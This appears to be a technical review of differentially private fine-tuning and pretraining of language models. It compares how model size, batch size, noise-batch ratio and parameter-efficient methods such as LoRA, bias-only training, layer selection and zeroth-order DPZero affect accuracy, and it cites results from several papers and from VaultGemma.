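The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, had a private perplexity of 4.51 on E2E, so private perplexity improves at every step up in size. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models also preserve more of their non-private quality. The BLEU scores support this, but perplexity does not. Private training multiplies perplexity by 1.26 at all three sizes, which is equivalent to adding about 0.23 to the average loss per token.

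Perplexity is probably the better measure here, because it follows directly from the loss that training minimizes. BLEU had almost stopped responding to size on E2E. The private GPT-2-XL scored 66.1, slightly below GPT-2-large at 66.7, although its perplexity was lower. (DART can't settle the matter. The published non-private perplexity of GPT-2-medium on that task, 2.67, is lower than GPT-2-XL's 2.83, which doesn't fit with their BLEU scores.)

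These runs used LoRA on two matrices in each attention layer, so even GPT-2-XL had only about 1.2 million trained parameters. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a larger pretrained model but gives little evidence about the effect of adding noise to 1.5 billion coordinates. Li and colleagues' Persona-Chat experiment trained all the weights of models of two sizes, and the proportional loss again barely depended on size.

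Yu and colleagues caution in a footnote that the models researchers called large in 2021 may have been small enough that the benefits of size still outweighed the extra noise. There is less evidence for models above 1.5 billion parameters, and it is less consistent. For instance, in the DP-GRAPE experiments of Mulrooney and colleagues, the larger of two OPT models did worse on one question-answering task and better on another.

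### Size and pretraining

Large pretrained models could do well in private fine-tuning because they have more parameters or because they have usually learned more from their pretraining data. Li and colleagues warn that their results on model size depend on which pretrained models they chose.

Persona-Chat allows a partial separation, because DialoGPT-medium has the same architecture and size as GPT-2-medium but received further pretraining on conversations from Reddit.

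| Model | Size | Pretrained on conversations | Rise in perplexity, ε = 8 | Rise in perplexity, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small | No | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-2-medium | Medium | No | 25% | 34% |
| DialoGPT-medium | Medium | Yes | 18% | 24% |

Nearly tripling the number of parameters had little effect on the proportional loss, but more relevant pretraining at a fixed size cut it by about 30%. This evidence comes from only one dataset and one pair of models, but it suggests that relevant pretraining reduces the loss from private training more than size does.

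The classification experiments fit this explanation. Li and colleagues also ran them in the usual way, with a new classifier on top of the pretrained model instead of a missing word to fill in. With the classifier, RoBERTa-base scored 85.9% on SST-2 at ε = 8. Moving to RoBERTa-large raised the score to 90.9%, but keeping RoBERTa-base and switching to the missing-word format raised it to 92.1%. On MNLI the format made no difference, while the larger model gained about 3 points. Li and colleagues also varied the words that stood for "positive" and "negative" on SST-2. Words that suited the pretrained model better improved private accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but had no significant effect without privacy. Noisy gradients make it harder for a private model to learn an awkward task format from the data.

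A plausible explanation for the constant ratios is that two effects roughly cancel. A larger model receives more noise, but it starts closer to a good solution and needs to learn less. It may also have to move in fewer directions. Yu and colleagues cite work by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that larger pretrained models need fewer dimensions for successful fine-tuning.

### A contrary result at 7 billion parameters

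Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune Pythia-1B, Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, CustomerSim, which contains simulated conversations with a customer-service bot, and SynBio, which contains invented biographies with personal details. They measured usefulness by the loss on test tokens that contain no personal information. On CustomerSim, DP-SGD worked well for the two smaller models but poorly for the two 7-billion-parameter ones, while LoRA without DP-SGD worked well at every size.

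Batch size is another possible explanation. Das and colleagues used smaller batches for larger models but tested the same values of σ (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) on each. The table shows the effect on CustomerSim at σ = 0.1, the value that worked best. The last column is the length of the noise divided by the greatest possible length of the clipped average.

| Model | Batch size B | Noise-batch ratio σ/B | Relative length of the noise |
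|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (σ = 0.8) | 1,024 | 0.00078 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 8 | 0.0125 | 400 |
| Gemma-2B | 4 | 0.025 | 1,100 |
| Llama2-7B | 2 | 0.05 | 4,200 |

The relative length of the noise is about 10.6 times greater for Llama2 than for Pythia. Llama2's smaller batch accounts for a factor of 4, and its larger number of parameters for a factor of 2.6. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of Llama2's poor result comes from its size.

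Even the Pythia run had a noise-batch ratio 16 times that of the running example. The learning rate was only 0.00005, a fifth of the non-private rate. Das and colleagues set σ directly, so the runs did not share a fixed ε. A σ of 0.1 probably gives very little formal protection. In Ramesh and colleagues' small GPT-2 experiment, it corresponded to ε = 1,311.

The training recipe seems to have hurt the model badly even without noise. On SCIQ, a set of science questions, Gemma's accuracy fell by about 70 points after private fine-tuning on CustomerSim and by about 75 points after ordinary full fine-tuning.

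Das and colleagues' result still describes a real problem for developers who use whatever batch fits on the GPU instead of splitting a larger one into pieces. Per-example gradients leave the least memory for the batch in the largest models, so these developers will find that larger models do worse.

### What a larger batch does to the noise

Increasing the batch size B divides the noise by a larger number, but it also raises the sampling rate B/n, so each record takes part in more steps and the accountant requires a higher σ. The net effect on training depends on the noise-batch ratio σ/B.

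An approximation called Gaussian differential privacy shows which effect is stronger. It summarizes a whole training run of K steps by a single number,

μ = (B/n) · √(K · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

An observer who sees the whole run then faces a problem about as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centers are μ standard deviations apart. With n = 130,000 examples, as in Persona-Chat, and δ = 1/(2n), a guarantee of ε = 8 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.6. Solving for σ with K = 1,000 steps gives the following values. They are slightly too low for the smaller batches because the approximation underestimates the privacy loss.

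| Batch size B | Noise multiplier σ | Noise-batch ratio σ/B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.52 | 0.00050 |
| 4,096 | 0.88 | 0.00022 |
| 16,384 | 2.6 | 0.00016 |
| 65,536 | 10 | 0.00015 |

Each row needs four times as much computation as the one before. The first fourfold increase cuts the ratio by more than half, and the last one by only about 3%. When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the formula becomes

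σ/B ≈ √K / (nμ).

This floor doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch can't bring the ratio below it. Only more data, fewer steps or a weaker privacy guarantee can lower the floor. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the returns from larger batches diminish at a batch size of around n√(ε/K), which is about 12,000 here.

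Going from 125 million to 7 billion parameters makes the noise vector 7.5 times as long if all weights are trained. To offset this, σ/B would have to fall by the same factor, from 0.00050 to about 0.00007. The lowest it can go on this dataset is 0.00015 at ε = 8 and 1,000 steps, so no batch size would be enough. With ten times as much data, that minimum would be ten times lower, and a large batch could offset the added noise. The RoBERTa and GPT-2 results suggest that pretrained models may not need the full offset, since their proportional loss stayed the same across model sizes without any.

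### Batch size and learning rate on E2E

Li and colleagues tested batch size by fine-tuning GPT-2 on E2E with DP-Adam at ε = 3. In one set of runs, they fixed the number of passes through the data, so a larger batch meant fewer updates. The best runs combined a large batch with a high learning rate and reached a BLEU score of about 62. Runs with a small batch and a low learning rate, the usual choice for non-private fine-tuning, did considerably worse. Adding clipping and noise to an existing non-private recipe without changing the batch size or learning rate would therefore lose much more accuracy than necessary.

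The high learning rate makes up for the smaller number of updates. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed in 2020 that scaling the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor should leave performance almost unchanged. Under that rule, the run with small values of both should have matched the run with large values of both, but it did not. The rule depends on σ growing as the square root of the sampling rate when the number of passes is fixed. This holds for large batches, but for small ones σ hardly falls as the batch shrinks, so the true noise is higher than the rule implies. On E2E, the rule failed at sampling rates below 1/256, or batches of fewer than about 165 examples.

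In another set of runs, Li and colleagues fixed the number of updates instead, so larger batches meant more passes through the data. In these runs, larger batches almost always gave better results at the same ε. Once the batch is moderately large, the average clipped gradient changes little in length, while the noise keeps shrinking with σ/B. Final text quality rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio early in training, so each doubling of the ratio brought a similar improvement, up to a limit.

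These experiments show that larger batches can recover much of the accuracy that a poor private setup loses, but the best private score at ε = 3 was still about 8 BLEU points below the 69.5 that GPT-2 reached without privacy.

### Scaling laws for private pretraining

For a fixed amount of computation, a developer must choose between a larger model, larger batches and more steps. Scaling laws are formulas or fitted curves that predict the loss for each choice. McKenna and colleagues produced scaling laws for models trained from scratch with differential privacy.

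They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to predict masked words in texts of 512 tokens. Every run used DP-Adam and normalized gradients, with batches of 1,024 examples for up to 128,000 steps. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the previous one, from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) down to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), as well as a run without noise. For each noisy setting they tried three learning rates. (Das and colleagues' runs with Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on CustomerSim had ratios above the highest in this range.)

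The fitted function predicts the loss from the model size d, the number of steps K and the noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues first smoothed the measured losses and adjusted them so that more noise never lowered the loss and more steps never raised it. They extended each training curve beyond 128,000 steps with the formula E + A/K^α, where E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each model size and noise level. They interpolated between the measured points on logarithmic scales.

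1. Choose a compute budget, a dataset size n and a privacy level ε.
2. List combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use up the compute budget. Training takes about 6 · d · B · T · K arithmetic operations, where T is the number of tokens in a sequence.
3. For each combination, use a privacy accountant to calculate σ/B.
4. Look up the predicted loss and pick the lowest.

This procedure uses runs with a batch size of 1,024 in place of runs with other batch sizes. It assumes that batch size affects the loss almost entirely through σ/B. Larger batches also reduce the random differences between batches, so the procedure may understate the benefit of larger batches.

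With 10²² training operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for non-private training is 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, the best private setup typically uses between 1,000 and 100,000, counting repeated passes.

Much of this difference arises because, for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model leaves less for large batches. One comparison used three baseline setups, each with 10¹⁹ operations and 10 million examples. One baseline trained a 335-million-parameter model for 7,500 steps with a batch size of 1,295, while another trained a 4.5-million-parameter model for 2,500 steps with a batch size of 283,061. The larger model, which was close to what non-private scaling laws recommend, performed very poorly at most privacy levels. A well-chosen setup matched the best baseline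 with a fifth of the computation.

The finding therefore means that computation is better used to reduce noise than to add parameters, not that adding parameters makes a private model worse when everything else stays the same. But McKenna and colleagues also found that, with 100 million examples and ε = 1, the loss nearly stopped improving beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at a model size of 114 million parameters. One would expect this if the amount of data and the privacy level set a minimum for σ/B.

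Scaling didn't return to normal even when the privacy guarantee was weak. An ε of 1,000 offers no meaningful formal protection against detecting whether a record was in the data, yet the best number of tokens per parameter still behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than like it does without privacy.

### VaultGemma

Google used an extended version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the largest open-weight model of this kind at its release. Google trained it on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

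The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It is weaker for a whole document, because a long document can fill several sequences and the data mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. Its noise-batch ratio was about 0.0000012, some 660 times lower than in the running example. VaultGemma has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its noise vector was only about 0.04 times as long as the largest possible clipped average, compared with 8.7 times for GPT-2. By this measure, the huge batch more than made up for the larger model.

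Training took a lot of computation. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or roughly 53,000 per parameter. The same computation could have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters under the non-private rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, SIQA contains questions about social situations, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The last three rows give the FactScores that Ramesh and colleagues measured on Wikipedia articles written by the models. All figures are percentages.

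| Test | VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| FactScore, older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma is far behind Gemma 3 on most of these tests and roughly level with GPT-2. The gap with Gemma 3 is largest on TriviaQA, which depends on remembering individual facts. On the science articles, VaultGemma does no better than GPT-2, even though its training data probably included those articles and GPT-2's could not have.

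Privacy accounts for only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 is newer and Google trained it with a different recipe. Gemma 2 2B is a better match for the data but has twice as many parameters. It scored 6 to 11 points above VaultGemma on the three sets of articles. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, private fine-tuning lowered scores on new articles by 2.5 to 6 points at the weaker privacy levels of ε = 8 and 16.

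Noise could still be the cause of the gap despite VaultGemma's short noise vector, because the ratio of 0.04 assumes that all the gradients point the same way. If they were all at right angles to one another, the noise would be at least 27 times as long as the clipped average. The true ratio must lie in between. Clipping could also cause part of the gap.

### Why fine-tuning may scale differently

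McKenna and colleagues list fine-tuning among the questions their scaling laws leave open. There are good reasons to expect a different answer there.

In private pretraining, a model has to learn everything from noisy gradients, and a larger model uses computation that could have gone into larger batches. In fine-tuning, the model has already been pretrained without noise. A larger model still needs more computation for each private step, but it starts with better language skills that used none of the privacy budget. The best size for a model trained privately from scratch therefore does not show which pretrained model is best to fine-tune.

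The amount of noise also differs. For a dataset the size of Persona-Chat, the lowest possible noise-batch ratio at ε = 8 and 1,000 steps is more than 100 times the ratio VaultGemma used. A model trained from scratch with so few examples and so much noise would be nearly useless. GPT-2, for example, had a very low BLEU score after private training from scratch on E2E.

Ramesh and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they repeated their invented-facts experiment on a GPT-2 with random initial weights. Even at ε = 1,311, this model had to see a fact 30 times per pass through the training data to learn it, and at stricter privacy levels it learned nothing. The pretrained model could still learn some facts at ε = 30.

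A scaling law for private fine-tuning would need separate inputs for the pretrained model's size and the amount of pretraining, along with the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. Fitting it would also require runs that combine several billion parameters with batches of at least a thousand examples. Neither the GPT-2 experiments nor those of Das and colleagues include such runs.

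## Does training fewer parameters help?

DP-SGD adds noise only to the parameters it trains, so freezing most of the model shortens the noise vector. In the running example, training all 125 million parameters produces noise of length 8.7, while training 150,000 produces noise of length 0.30. If the length of the noise causes the loss of accuracy, training so few parameters should raise the private model's accuracy considerably. But if only a few directions of the gradient matter, most of the noise does little harm, and removing it should change accuracy little.

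Freezing weights can lower accuracy even without differential privacy, so a fair test has to compare how much accuracy each method loses when clipping and noise are added.

### When freezing parameters should pay off

Zhang and Xie give a criterion for this choice. If DP-SGD trains only k of the d parameters, it discards the part of the average clipped gradient that belongs to the frozen ones. The squared error in the gradient is then the squared length of the discarded part plus k(σC/B)² of noise. With all parameters trained, the squared error is d(σC/B)². Freezing therefore helps when

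squared length of the discarded gradient < (d − k)(σC/B)².

In the running example, the left side can't exceed 1, while the right side approaches 76 as k shrinks. Freezing any 1.7 million parameters meets the criterion, but so does freezing all of them, which prevents the model from learning. The criterion allows this because an estimate of zero is closer to the true gradient than an estimate with noise of length 8.7. SGD can still learn from the noisy estimate, though, by taking many small steps. Zhang and Xie call the criterion a one-step proxy.

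The earlier formula for the greatest expected improvement in one step gives a stricter test. Suppose that the curvature is equal in all directions, and that all per-example gradients are identical and much longer than C. Zhang and Xie's algorithm drops the frozen coordinates before clipping, so the remaining gradient still has length C afterward. If the trained parameters hold a share ρ of the gradient's squared length, freezing the rest multiplies the best possible improvement by

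ρ · (1 + d(σ/B)²) / (1 + k(σ/B)²).

| Trained parameters | Share ρ | Improvement relative to training all |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Best 10% | 0.86 | 7.7 |
| Random 150,000 | 0.0012 | 0.08 |
| 150,000, break-even | 0.014 | 1 |

Zhang and Xie measured the share of 0.86 in an image model, for the 10% of coordinates with the largest gradients. By this calculation, freezing parameters at random doesn't help, and freezing nearly all of them at random is very harmful. The benefit comes from training parameters that hold a disproportionately large share of the gradient.

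Finding those parameters privately is difficult. Zhang and Xie's method, TP-TopK, starts with a short private run on all parameters. It averages the squared noisy gradient of each coordinate, subtracts the known noise variance and keeps the coordinates with the highest scores. In the running example, after 100 such steps, each score would have a random error of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁸. The mean squared gradient per coordinate is at most 8 × 10⁻⁹, so only coordinates far above the average could be distinguished from noise. Zhang and Xie tested the method on image models trained from scratch, so their results don't show how well it would work on a pretrained language model.

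### Five ways to fine-tune GPT-2

Li and colleagues compared several methods on the E2E restaurant descriptions, using the smallest GPT-2. Besides full fine-tuning, they tried LoRA, prefix-tuning, training only the top two of the model's 12 blocks, and RGP, an earlier method designed to reduce noise. Prefix-tuning freezes the model and trains vectors that act like extra tokens in front of the text. Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings on E2E and averaged three runs. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with reference texts. The figure of 14 million parameters for the top two blocks comes from the size of GPT-2's blocks.

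| Method | Trained parameters | BLEU, ε = 8 | ROUGE-L, ε = 8 | ROUGE-L, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million | 63.2 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| Top two blocks | About 14 million | 26.9 | 46.4 | 68.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | About 10 million | 49.3 | 60.7 | 70.8 |
| LoRA | About 0.15 million | 63.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| RGP | Not reported | 58.5 | 65.0 | 68.8 |

Accuracy under differential privacy does not consistently rise or fall with the number of trained parameters. Full fine-tuning and LoRA each lose about 6.3 BLEU points when trained privately, although the noise vector in full fine-tuning is 29 times as long as LoRA's at the same noise multiplier, batch size and clipping threshold. Prefix-tuning and training only the top two blocks lose much more, even though both train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Limited capacity can't explain these larger losses, because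 without privacy all five methods score within 3 ROUGE-L points of one another.

On the noise view, LoRA's advantage should grow as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. At ε = 3, however, LoRA's BLEU score was 58.2 and full fine-tuning's was 61.5. (Their ROUGE-L scores were almost equal, so this is weak evidence that LoRA is worse.)

Part of the pattern is specific to E2E. On DART, a harder dataset with tables on many topics, prefix-tuning scored 52.6 in ROUGE-L at ε = 8, only 2 points below full fine-tuning. Training only the top two blocks also failed on DART, scoring 10.0 compared with 49.4 without privacy.

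Freezing the wrong parts of a model can also hurt performance without differential privacy. When Li and colleagues froze the embedding table and the output layer in their dialogue experiments, perplexity was much worse and the models often produced seemingly arbitrary characters.

Yu, Naik and colleagues, working at the same time, got strong private results with LoRA and with adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted between frozen layers. Dadsetan and Rudzicz cite this work to support the view that lower-rank models suit private training better. The results show that training about a million parameters can be enough. Showing that fewer parameters are better also requires a comparison with full fine-tuning under good settings, and an early comparison used poor settings for full fine-tuning.

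### RGP and the mixed-precision bug

Da Yu and colleagues proposed reparameterized gradient perturbation (RGP) in 2021. It writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices plus a remainder. DP-SGD clips and adds noise to only the thin matrices' gradients, and RGP builds the update for the whole weight matrix from these noisy gradients. In their experiments, RGP did considerably better than full fine-tuning, which seemed to confirm that noise in many dimensions was the problem.

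Li and colleagues found a bug in the code for that comparison. Mixed-precision training saves time by storing some numbers in 16 bits. Very small gradients would round to zero in this format, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor K before the backward pass and divides the gradients by K afterward. In private training, the program must also multiply the clipping threshold and the noise by K, but the code left them unchanged.

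Suppose K is 1,000 and a gradient has length 0.5. The scaled gradient has length 500, clipping with C = 1 cuts it to 1, and dividing by K leaves 0.001. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so the privacy guarantee still holds, but the effective clipping threshold is C/1,000. With plain SGD, every step would be far too short. Adam should mostly compensate because it divides by the gradient's typical size, but Li and colleagues found that it typically did not. One possible reason is that Adam adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters when gradients are this small. K also changes during training, which disturbs Adam's running averages.

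After they fixed the bug, full fine-tuning on SST-2 with the same code gave results similar to their own. The table compares the methods' results on RoBERTa-base at ε = 8, in percent. RGP used a new classifier on top of the model, while Li and colleagues ran full fine-tuning both with a classifier and with the missing-word format.

| Task | RGP, classifier | Full, classifier | Full, missing word |
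|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.5 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| QQP | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| QNLI | 87.2 | 84.8 | 87.9 |
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 92.1 |

Full fine-tuning beats RGP on all four tasks when it uses the missing-word format, but each method wins on two when full fine-tuning uses a classifier, so some of full fine-tuning's advantage comes from the format. When Li and colleagues gave RGP the missing-word format as well, its accuracy rose to 82.0% on MNLI and 87.2% on QNLI, about a point below full fine-tuning. They did little tuning for these runs, so the remaining gap may not be meaningful.

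### What else LoRA changes

LoRA changes more than d, which makes it an imperfect test of the noise view. It freezes a weight matrix with p rows and q columns and adds to it the product UVᵀ, where U has p rows, V has q rows and both have only r columns. DP-SGD adds noise to both matrices. If the noise changes U by N and V by M, the product becomes

(U + N)(V + M)ᵀ = UVᵀ + NVᵀ + UMᵀ + NMᵀ.

The last term is noise multiplied by noise, which doesn't occur in full fine-tuning. Wang and Zhang (2026) show in *PRISM* that if the entries of N and M have standard deviation τ, the two middle terms together have an expected squared length of τ²(p‖V‖² + q‖U‖²), and the last term has an expected squared length of pqrτ⁴.

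In a 768 by 768 layer with r = 4, suppose the squared lengths of U and V sum to 1 and τ is 0.001, which is roughly how far DP-Adam moves each entry in a step when the learning rate is 0.001 and noise dominates. After one step, the squared length of the last term is 0.3% of that of the middle terms. But τ² grows with the number of steps as noise accumulates, so the last term is as large as the middle terms after about 325 steps. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a synthetic example, where LoRA's weights moved less than those in full fine-tuning when there was little noise and more when there was a lot.

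With LoRA, how strongly DP-SGD clips also depends on the relative scale of the matrices U and V. Multiplying U by 10 and dividing V by 10 leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged, but it divides the gradient for U by 10 and multiplies the gradient for V by 10. If both gradients had length 1, their combined length rises from 1.4 to 10, and with C = 1 DP-SGD shrinks the same example's gradient seven times as much. The noise in the product also depends on this arbitrary scaling, and Wang and Zhang show that this noise can grow without limit.

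Training only one of the two matrices removes the noise-times-noise term, but the size of the frozen matrix still affects the noise. Wang and Zhang's method, PRISM, instead clips the change in the product of the two matrices and adds noise to that. The noise in a layer then has length (σC/B)√(r(p + q − r)), however U and V are scaled. In the 768 by 768 layer, this length is 0.06, compared with 0.60 in full fine-tuning.

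Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, blame the use of one clipping threshold for all layers. In their method, a controller sets a separate threshold for each pair of LoRA matrices and adjusts σ during training. On models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, they report perplexities on average 5.4% lower than those of seven other private methods. But the controller uses gradient lengths and losses without added noise, and their privacy-loss formula covers only the noisy gradients, so the true ε may be higher than stated.

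LoRA's clearer practical advantage is that it saves memory. With 150,000 trained parameters, the per-example gradients for a batch of 1,024 take up about 0.6 GB, instead of 512 GB when all parameters are trained. A developer with limited memory can therefore use larger batches, which reduce the noise at any d.

### Training only the biases

A bias is a number that a layer adds to one of its outputs. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains only the biases, which are about 0.1% of the parameters. The gradient for a layer's biases is the sum of its output gradients over all tokens. It has p numbers for a layer with p outputs, and computing it doesn't require the layer's inputs.

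Private bias-only training reportedly runs 2 to 30 times faster than private full fine-tuning, uses 2 to 8 times less memory, and matches the best previously reported private accuracy. Training a thousandth of the parameters makes the noise vector about 32 times shorter. If noise length were the main limit on accuracy, bias-only training should clearly beat full fine-tuning, unless freezing the other parameters loses about as much accuracy as the shorter noise gains.

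### Choosing which layers to train

*DP-SelFT* describes a way to choose whole layers to train without spending much of the privacy budget.

1. A commercial language model writes candidate texts from a general prompt, such as a request for a movie review.
2. Each private record votes for the most similar candidate. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular candidates and labels them by a noisy majority vote. By default, this uses ε = 0.3.
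3. For each candidate set of layers, the algorithm trains a temporary model on these synthetic texts. It disturbs the updates in the most harmful direction, by about as much as privacy noise would, and checks the accuracy.
4. It trains the best set of layers on the private data with the rest of the privacy budget.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over four classification tasks for RoBERTa-large and OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters. "Attention only" means training just the attention layers.

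| Model and ε | All parameters | LoRA | Attention only | DP-SelFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 1 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, 5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, 10 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| OPT-350M, 1 | 59.9 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| OPT-350M, 5 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| OPT-350M, 10 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

DP-SelFT beats the best of the other methods by 0.4 to 2.4 points. LoRA trains by far the fewest parameters, but on OPT-350M it scores 4 to 7 points below full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-large, LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning at ε = 1, where the noise is strongest, and better only at weaker privacy levels. If the harm came mainly from adding noise to many parameters, LoRA should have its largest advantage at ε = 1.

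Cutting d did not reliably help in these experiments, even though their high noise should have favored a small d. Each used only 1,024 training records and batches of 64. By the Gaussian approximation, ε = 5 then requires σ of about 1.9, so the noise-batch ratio is nearly 40 times that of the running example.

Which layers are trained matters more than how many. DP-SelFT's accuracy on MNLI peaked with 15 trained layers, fell slowly with more and collapsed with fewer than 9. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, so training 15 reduces the norm of the noise by only about a fifth. At ε = 1, DP-SelFT reached 77.0% on MNLI, slightly above the 76.3% from full fine-tuning. Selecting layers by ordinary training on the synthetic texts, without the disturbance, gave only 67.0%.

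### Choosing directions instead of layers

The gradient's strongest directions don't necessarily correspond to particular layers or single parameters. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* therefore restricts training to 32 or 64 directions in RoBERTa-base's 125-million-dimensional parameter space. It first fine-tunes the full model for one pass through the data, takes the directions from the path the parameters follow, and then trains only along those directions.

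The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 4. IMDB is a set of long movie reviews. The last column shows runs that also found the directions privately, using ε = 3 to find them and ε = 1 for the other stage.

| Task | No privacy | Full | LoRA | Adapters | Subspace | Subspace, fully private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1 | 75.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 78.9 |
| IMDB | 94.2 | 78.9 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
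| QNLI | 92.5 | 60.0 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 92.1 | 65.7 |
| MNLI | 87.8 | 33.5 | 43.3 | 75.7 | 86.8 | 35.8 |

The strong results in the subspace column may not show that training in few dimensions helps, because those runs appear to have found the directions without adding noise. If so, the stated ε doesn't account for what the directions reveal about the data. In the published algorithm, the second stage also starts from the first stage's weights, so some of the accuracy may come from non-private training. In the fully private runs, the method did worse than LoRA and adapters on every task.

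Taking the directions from another dataset avoids this problem if that dataset is public. Accuracy was 90.1% on SST-2 with directions from IMDB, and 90.9% on IMDB with directions from SST-2. These results are 1 to 2 points above the better of LoRA and adapters.

The large gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA in the table may be partly due to the training settings. The full fine-tuning run scored 33.5% on MNLI, about what guessing among three answers would give, while Li and colleagues reached 82.5% with the same model at the stricter ε = 3. The runs in the table used batches of only 32 and one learning rate for all the private baselines. When noise dominates, DP-Adam moves every trained weight by about the learning rate in each step. At the rate used here, 0.0005, the random movement of all 125 million weights together has a length of about 5.6 per step. Full fine-tuning would need a lower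 rate than LoRA to keep this movement small. Training fewer parameters can therefore help a lot when the settings are poor, but better settings remove most of the advantage.

### Adding noise to a single number

*DPZero* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) appears to take the idea to its limit by adding noise to one number per step instead of d. The method is zeroth-order, meaning that it estimates slopes from loss values without computing a gradient.

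1. Draw a random direction u of length √d, without using the data.
2. For each example, compute the loss after moving the weights a small distance λ along u and after moving them the same distance the opposite way. Divide the difference by 2λ to get the slope along u.
3. Clip each slope to between −C and C, and average the slopes.
4. Add noise to this average.
5. Move the weights along u by the noisy average times the learning rate.

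The direction contains no information about the data, so only the slope needs protection. The method doesn't need a backward pass or per-example gradients, which saves a lot of memory.

The calculation for a single step suggests that noise in one dimension does as much harm as noise in the entire gradient. In the running example, the noise in the averaged slope has a standard deviation of 0.00078. The algorithm then multiplies this noise by u, which has length √d, or about 11,180, so the noise typically moves the weights by 8.7 times the learning rate, the same distance as in DP-SGD. *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (2024), which proposes nearly the same algorithm, however, states the natural expectation that noise in one dimension will do less harm.

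The noise in zeroth-order training also raises the expected loss by the same amount as in DP-SGD. Moving along a random direction u by a random amount with standard deviation ησC/B raises the expected loss by ½η²(σC/B)² · uᵀHu. Averaged over random directions, uᵀHu equals tr(H), so the average increase equals the noise term for DP-SGD. Zeroth-order training has another source of error that DP-SGD lacks, because a random direction captures very little of the gradient.

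Zhang and colleagues' theory fits this calculation. Their bound on the squared length of the gradient is of order √(R · log(1/δ))/(nε), apart from logarithmic factors. R is the effective rank, an upper limit on the ratio of tr(H) to the greatest curvature in any direction. If the curvature is equal in all directions, R equals d, and the bound grows as √d, like the usual bound for private gradient descent. If the curvature in the ith direction falls as 1/i, R is only about 19 for 125 million parameters. The shape of the loss removes the dependence on d, not the smaller number of noisy values.

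Adding noise to a single number avoids a problem specific to zeroth-order methods. A simpler approach would multiply each slope by u before clipping and then add noise to all d coordinates. To guarantee that nothing is clipped, it would need a threshold proportional to d, because a gradient could point exactly along u. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error bound for this approach grows as d^1.5 in general, and in proportion to d when the effective rank is small. Typical slopes are far smaller than the worst case, so DPZero can use a much lower threshold.

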